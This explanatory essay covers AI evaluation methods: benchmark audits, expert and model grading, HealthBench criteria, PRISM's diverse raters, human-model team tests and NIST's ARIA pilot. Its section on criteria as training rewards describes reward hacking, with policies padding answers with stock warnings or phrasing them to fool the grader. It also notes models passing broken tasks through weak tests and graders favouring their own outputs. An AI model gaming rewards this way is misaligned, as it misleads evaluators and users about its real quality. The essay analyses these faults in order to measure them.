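OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. It withdrew that recommendation later in 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports an audit of 731 public tasks. AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and five engineers reviewed each task. The agents marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and the engineers marked 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

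The top score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. This is partly because some broken tasks have weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers identified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%, so automatic review may miss many of the faults that inflate scores.

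OpenAI's first audit may have missed such faults partly because it selected problems that o3 often failed, and models tend to pass problems with weak tests. Reviewing a sample of successful attempts, as METR did, is a better way to find these faults.

### Cost and disagreement

OpenAI recommends more evaluations written in private and graded by experts, and gives GDPval as an example. Private tasks make contamination less likely, although the requests and files for 220 of GDPval's tasks are now public. Grading time is the greater obstacle. A comparison took a GDPval grader more than an hour on average, so testing one model required roughly 2,000 hours of professional work. A developer can't do this for several versions of a model each week.

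HealthBench reduces the cost of expert grading by using experts mainly at the beginning. Once physicians have written the criteria, a model can grade any number of answers. But a fixed list of criteria can't give credit for a good idea that nobody expected, as an expert grading GDPval can.

For GDPval, OpenAI also built a model grader. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Guessing would give about 50% agreement, although ties complicate the calculation. The five-point gap is therefore larger than it looks, because the model grader achieves about three-quarters of the human graders' improvement over chance.

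The model grader is also least reliable on strong models, which developers would most want it to grade. It agrees with human graders more often on weak models, whose work is easy to tell from an expert's. OpenAI based the grader on GPT-5, and it also agreed less with experts about the work of strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. They recommend human experts as the main method and exclude 12 of the 220 tasks from automatic grading, for reasons such as the grader's lack of internet access or poor handling of sound.

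Disagreement between experts affects averages less than single verdicts. Claude's 47.6% came from 1,980 comparisons over 220 tasks. The margin of error would be about 2 points if all the comparisons were independent, and about 7 if the nine comparisons on each task always agreed. Either margin is small enough to separate Claude from GPT-4o, but only the smaller one would distinguish Claude's result from 50%, and only barely. More graders would reduce the error from random disagreement, but wouldn't correct for a preference that most of them share, such as one for attractive slides.

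### Tasks without their usual context

Professionals rated 89% of the public GDPval tasks as well specified. At work, much of the difficulty is finding out what a client or manager wants, and the benchmark excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, unwritten knowledge or specialised software. To test the effect of less detailed requests, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

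*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) presents GDPWorks, a set of 83 further tasks covering 36 occupations that GDPval lacks. The median task takes an expert 4 hours and includes six reference files, compared with 2.34 hours and one file for GDPval by the same researchers' count. These tasks may be closer to real work in some respects, but the model still can't ask a colleague questions.

Adding context to a test can make its scores more consistent but the test less realistic. In HealthBench, the odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Benchmark designers could reduce disagreement somewhat by supplying the missing facts, though Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation. But a benchmark that always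 supplied those facts would no longer test whether the model asks for what users leave out.

Coding tests have the same problem. OpenAI counts a SWE-bench Pro task as broken if the description omits something the tests require. This is fair, because the model can't ask anyone for the missing information. A programmer given an equally vague request can ask the person who wrote it, and knowing when to ask is part of the job. To test that skill, a benchmark would need a person or a realistic simulation to answer the model's questions.

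### Criteria as training rewards

Criteria like HealthBench's can also serve as rewards in training. Once experts have written them, a model grader can score any answer, and reinforcement learning can train a model to score higher. This makes automatic rewards possible in subjects without an answer key. Criteria written by physicians are probably a better guide to good medical advice than users' thumbs-up ratings. METR suggested that model graders might narrow the gap it found in code if they could judge quality well enough to supply a reward.

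But a policy trained on criteria may learn to collect points without helping the reader more. Suppose that a typical list has 20 positive points, and that a standard paragraph of warnings earns 5 extra points in 30% of conversations and loses 5 in 5% of them. Adding it to every answer raises the average score by:

(0.30 × 5 − 0.05 × 5) / 20 = 0.0625

That is about 6 percentage points, although the paragraph adds nothing to the score in at least 65% of conversations. Training would reinforce the habit unless the developer penalised length or the physicians had written a criterion against irrelevant warnings. The policy could also learn to make mistakes that no criterion describes, or to use phrases that lead the grader to mark a criterion as met. Researchers found the same problems when they optimised policies against reward models.

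The criteria then become less useful for evaluation, even if the developer keeps the test conversations out of training. Physicians tend to want similar things in similar cases, so a policy trained on one set of criteria can learn what other sets probably contain. Some of what it learns improves its answers, such as putting emergency advice first, and some only pads them. Evaluators can't tell the two apart from a score on similar criteria.

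Experts who compare finished answers without a list of criteria can notice padding and mistakes that such a list didn't anticipate. A cheaper check is to have different physicians write new criteria for the same conversations after training. If the two sets are equally demanding, and the score rises from 0.50 to 0.70 on the old criteria but only from 0.50 to 0.55 on the new ones, three-quarters of the gain was specific to the old criteria. This check still misses anything that both groups of physicians overlooked.

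## Evaluation by the people affected and in field trials

Experts can judge whether a diagnosis or a piece of code is sound, but they are seldom the people affected by a model's answers. Some researchers therefore want to involve more of the affected people in evaluation. They start by criticising how RLHF collects human judgements.

*Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) examines the three aims in its title, which many developers have adopted since Askell and colleagues proposed them in 2021. Developers seldom define them precisely. In an influential paper, Anthropic's researchers wrote that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit".

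The workers also judge examples out of context, but many of the harms researchers have documented arise from how people and institutions use a model. For example, a worker who reads instructions for locating a phone cannot tell whether they will help someone who has lost one or endanger someone who has left a violent partner.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also object to asking which of two answers is less harmful, because both may be harmful. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so a choice between two dangerous answers can have the same effect on a reward model as a choice between two safe ones. Paid workers may also choose what they think a Western employer wants. If they do, recruiting in more countries would do little to widen the range of values.

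General-purpose models make this harder. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues borrow the term "curse of flexibility" from Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety. Flexible software can do so many things that nobody fully understands what it should and should not do. Agreeing with a user may be right in one setting and dangerous in another, and raters can't foresee every setting. Fixing the objective mismatch that Lambert and Calandra described would not solve this, because even a reward model that perfectly predicted the raters' choices would be predicting choices made without context.

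The paper accepts that RLHF has improved models. It relies on other people's research, so it can't show how much of the harm comes from the setting and how much a rater could have spotted in the text. The medical study, in which people did far worse than the models they consulted, is stronger evidence that the setting matters.

A strict definition of a good answer reflects its author's views, whereas a loose one lets raters apply their own understanding, so they may notice things the author missed. But this works only if the developer keeps track of how raters differ, because a single reward model blends their views. Loose definitions are also easier to defend for tone and values than for facts, since a rater may be wrong about drug doses, for example. And they give raters no more context than strict definitions do.

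### PRISM: 1,500 people and 21 models

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let participants apply their own standards and recorded who they were. The 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023.

Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they thought a model should behave. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models, each instructed to use no more than 50 words, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the highest-rated model. The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants could not see. The researchers gave no guidelines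 about what made an answer good.

In the survey, participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were divided on whether a model should share their values, with an average score of 54 and ratings spread widely on both sides. The priorities they stated in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer, so asking people what they value can't replace observing which answers they choose.

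Model rankings depended on who rated the models and what they discussed. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. The open model Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite.

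Some of these shifts may be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 people were very noisy, and they highlighted the largest rise and fall in each group. Those changes would look striking even if the groups had the same tastes. Better evidence of real disagreement is that ratings still differed among people who asked nearly the same question, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists.

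OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, and open models such as Zephyr did better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation topics, the participants or the incentives might explain the differences. The 50-word limit may also have mattered, since it removed most of the advantage that long answers have on Arena.

PRISM's participants are far from representative of the world's population. All of them spoke English and worked on the same online platform, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Only the British and American samples, of 300 people each, were designed to match a national census.

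### How the sample can change the winner

A worked example shows how the mix of raters can reverse a result when nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 60% of group X prefer model A to model B, but only 10% of group Y do. If group X makes up a share x of the sample, then:

A's share of votes = 0.6x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.5x

A loses with 45% of the votes when X is 70% of the sample and wins with 55% when X is 90%. The result switches when X is 80%.

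Collecting more votes doesn't correct an unrepresentative sample. A million votes from a sample that is 90% group X would put support for A at 55% with a tiny margin of error. If only half of the model's actual users belong to X, true support for A is 35%.

A developer who knows each voter's group can correct for this by weighting the groups by their share of users. PRISM makes this possible because it links every rating to a profile, while Chatbot Arena's votes come without one. But weighting can't make up for having few raters from a group. If a sample of 100 includes ten people from group Y, the estimate of their support for A has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, and weighting them up to half the total increases the effect of that error on the overall result.

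Kirk and colleagues used their census-matched participants to test how sampling affects which model is chosen. They drew random groups, found the model each group rated highest on average, and calculated how the wider population rated that model. Groups of 10 or 20 picked worse models more often than groups of 100. In the American sample, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than mixed groups of the same size.

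Groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose slightly better for the American population as a whole than representative groups did, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. A developer who checked only the overall average would have preferred the all-white groups.

### Giving raters real alternatives

Raters with different values can express those differences only if the answers they choose between also differ in values. Suppose a user asks whether to turn down a job abroad to care for a parent, and every candidate answer advises putting the career first. A rater who thinks family duty should come first can only pick the best-written version of advice they reject, so the resulting data record a preference about style.

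*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) concludes that many leading models give answers that vary much less than people's preferences do. As a result, the usual way of collecting comparisons fails to capture disagreements, even along major divisions in global values. The researchers propose negatively correlated (NC) sampling, which deliberately produces candidate answers that differ from one another, and report that standard training methods learn diverse preferences better from the resulting comparisons.

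They used the method to build Community Alignment, which they described at its release as the largest open multilingual preference dataset. Several people judge the same prompts and explain their choices in their own words. This makes disagreement easier to interpret than in PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts, so two people's ratings may differ because they asked about different things.

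Better comparisons reveal disagreement but don't determine how a model should handle it, and they still record only what people think of an answer when they read it.

### People and models tested together

Another approach is to score what people achieve with a model. Researchers at Stanford University introduced an early framework for this, HALIE, in 2022. It measures the interaction as well as the final product, and includes users' own experience as well as outsiders' judgements. The researchers tested four language models on five tasks, including crossword puzzles, summarising and question answering, and found that the model that scored better on its own did not always give better results with a person.

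In 2025, Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed "centaur evaluations", named after the chess term for a human and computer playing as a team. *UpBench* (2025) summarises the proposal as a shift from testing models alone to testing people and models solving tasks together, to measure how much a model adds to human ability.

The result depends on what one compares the team with:

benefit to the person = team's score − person's score alone

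benefit of teamwork = team's score − the higher of the two separate scores

If a person scores 50% alone, a model scores 80% alone and the two together score 70%, the person gains 20 points from the model, but the team does 10 points worse than the model alone. A person deciding whether to use the model needs to know the 20-point gain, while an employer deciding whether to keep a person in the process needs to know the 10-point shortfall and have some idea of which mistakes each would make.

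*CentaurEval* (2025) applies the idea to programming. Its tasks contain requirements that current models can't work out from the description, and tedious parts that are inefficient to do by hand. Participants rated the tasks as highly realistic. But because the designers chose tasks that favour teamwork, a good result for teams wouldn't show that they do better on programming in general. The tasks also date quickly, since a newer model may manage the parts that once needed a person.

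Tests of people working with a model need many participants because users vary so much. If 50% of people succeed with one model and 55% with another, a developer would need about 1,600 people for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In a benchmark, the developer can give both models the same questions, which removes much of the noise, but a person who has solved a task with one model can't attempt it afresh with another.

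The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) acknowledges that this kind of evaluation is difficult but calls the obstacles surmountable and similar in scale to others the field has overcome. Measuring success rates may not be enough, however. *UpBench* cites a study by Honeycutt and colleagues, which found that letting people give feedback could reduce their trust in a system even as its accuracy improved. A team test that measured only accuracy would miss this loss of trust, which affects whether people keep using the system.

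### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combines scripted tests with human testers in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing: model testing to confirm claimed abilities, red teaming to stress-test the application, and field testing to examine how people engage with it in regular use.

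Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications had to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary restrictions, or plan trips. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious risks, with spoilers, for instance, representing private or dangerous information. This made the tests safe to run, but an application that withholds spoilers might still disclose someone's medical records.

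For the meal planner, the scripted prompts asked how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for eight people, for under $50, for someone with a nut allergy and for someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to get recipes with forbidden ingredients. Field testers planned a meal around their own preferences and then filled in a questionnaire. Annotators read the conversations and recorded faults, including when the application released forbidden content or withheld permitted content, so it couldn't do well just by refusing.

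*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. The overall score is the highest of the scores at the three levels.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

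Greenberg and colleagues warn against ranking the applications, which did different tasks and have scores without margins of error. Comparing each application's results across the levels of testing is more informative. The travel planner and the television application seemed less risky in scripted tests than when people used them, while the meal planner seemed much riskier in scripted tests.

They offer three possible reasons for the meal planner's result: field testers may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble what people ask. NIST (2025) published separate scores for each question with the pilot report, which help narrow down the reasons. Annotators answered five of the same questions about the scripted and the field conversations, and the meal planner's scores on these averaged 6.30 in model testing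 and 2.84 in field testing. Annotators therefore also found fewer faults in the field conversations, so testers missing faults can't be the main explanation.

The difference may still be partly due to chance, because the worst model-testing scores came from small samples. Using the highest score as the overall result tends to exaggerate such errors, as choosing the best of several variants did on Arena. Averaging the three levels would have given the meal planner 4.16 instead of 6.30.

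The pilot was also too small to find uncommon failures. It had 51 red teamers but only 19 field testers. If an application gave harmful advice in 2% of conversations and all 19 testers used it once, there would be a 68% chance that none of them received any.

Annotators found some faults hard to judge. When NIST asked whether an application had broken its rules, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of the 741 judgements that reached that question.

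NIST describes field testing as taking place in "pseudo-real world conditions". Testers were told to imagine that they wanted to plan a meal or a trip, and they reported in a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Like the experiments on sycophancy, this measures what people intend to do. A trial that tracked what people cooked and whether it made them ill would come closer to measuring harm, but it would need many more participants and stricter safeguards.

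The pilot shows that one evaluation can combine scripts, attackers and ordinary users, and that these can give very different impressions of the same application. It doesn't show which of them best predicts harm after release. ARIA is not a certification scheme, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. NIST has continued to develop the approach and lists a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, dated September 2026.

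### Cost, speed and repetition

Paying participants need not be the main expense. PRISM's participants spent 70 minutes on average and were paid £9 an hour, so 1,500 people worked about 1,750 hours for roughly £15,750, excluding platform fees and researchers' time. That is fewer hours than GDPval's professional graders needed to assess a single model. Crowdworkers can't replace those graders on a legal memo, but they are a relatively cheap source of evidence on questions of value, where no profession has special authority.

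A greater difficulty is that these evaluations take too long to help a developer choose between this week's versions. Kirk and colleagues collected their data in a month and published it in April 2024, by which time Google and Anthropic had released successors to PaLM 2 and Claude 2. NIST published its pilot report 18 months after the plan.

Findings about people stay useful longer than rankings of models. More than two years after the original PRISM conversations, *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the data to study how to adapt models to individual users. A developer could occasionally run a large study to learn which groups disagree and about what, then write cheaper tests that cover those disagreements.

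Human trials are also hard to repeat exactly. A researcher can send the same scripted prompts to every new model, but a person's second message depends on the model's first reply. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that letting participants choose their own subjects made controlled comparisons harder. They published their data and code, so others can check the analysis even if they can't recreate the conversations. Outsiders can't always check a trial's analysis. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the government never published the results of a two-day ARIA red-teaming event, which found 139 new ways to break AI systems.

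NIST has also started an AI Technology Evaluation programme, set out in July (NIST, 2026), in which developers submit models for testing on hidden data with common scoring rules. This protects against contamination and makes comparisons easier to repeat, but unlike a field trial, it can't show what users do with the answers.

### When groups disagree

A perfectly representative sample would show how many people prefer each model, but someone would still have to decide whose preference counts. Suppose that group X makes up 85% of users in the earlier example, and that people in X rate A 5 points higher than B on average, while people in Y rate A 40 points lower than B. It would be reasonable to go by the larger group's average, which favors A, or by the average across all users, which favors B.

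| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most votes | A | 52.5% of users prefer it |
| Highest average rating | B | Y's strong dislike of A outweighs X's mild liking |
| Best outcome for the less satisfied group | B | 40% of X prefer B, but only 10% of Y prefer A |
| A separate choice for each group | A for X, B for Y | 64.5% of users get the model they prefer |

Each rule has a weakness. Voting doesn't capture how strongly people feel. Average ratings do, but Kirk and colleagues caution that one person's rating of 80 may not mean the same as another's. Protecting the less satisfied group lets 15% of users overrule a majority. Separate models please more people overall, but 40% of X and 10% of Y still get the model they like less.

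PRISM suggests that this is a practical problem. American participants shown the most popular model alongside three others drawn at random would have chosen it at most 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance. More than half of the time, then, a participant given the most popular model would have preferred one of the others, though this doesn't mean that a majority preferred any particular rival.

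Adapting the model to each person avoids choosing a single winner, but it may make the model more sycophantic. Kirk and colleagues also point out that some people's preferences conflict with their own interests or those of others, so satisfying every user is not always the right aim.

Companies usually make these choices, and Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues complain that users seldom learn who supplied the preferences. ARIA would give part of the decision to agencies and industries. According to GovCIO Media, later versions will let them adapt the scores to the risks they are willing to accept. Two agencies could then reach opposite conclusions from the same results, which is reasonable if they serve different people and both publish the scores for each group and the rule they used to combine them.

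Even then, some of the people affected would have no vote. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that helps a doctor write clinical notes. The doctor can rate the model, but a mistake in the notes affects the patient, who may never see them. Preference datasets and tests of human-model teams would both miss the effect on the patient unless the evaluators included patients or measured what happened to them.
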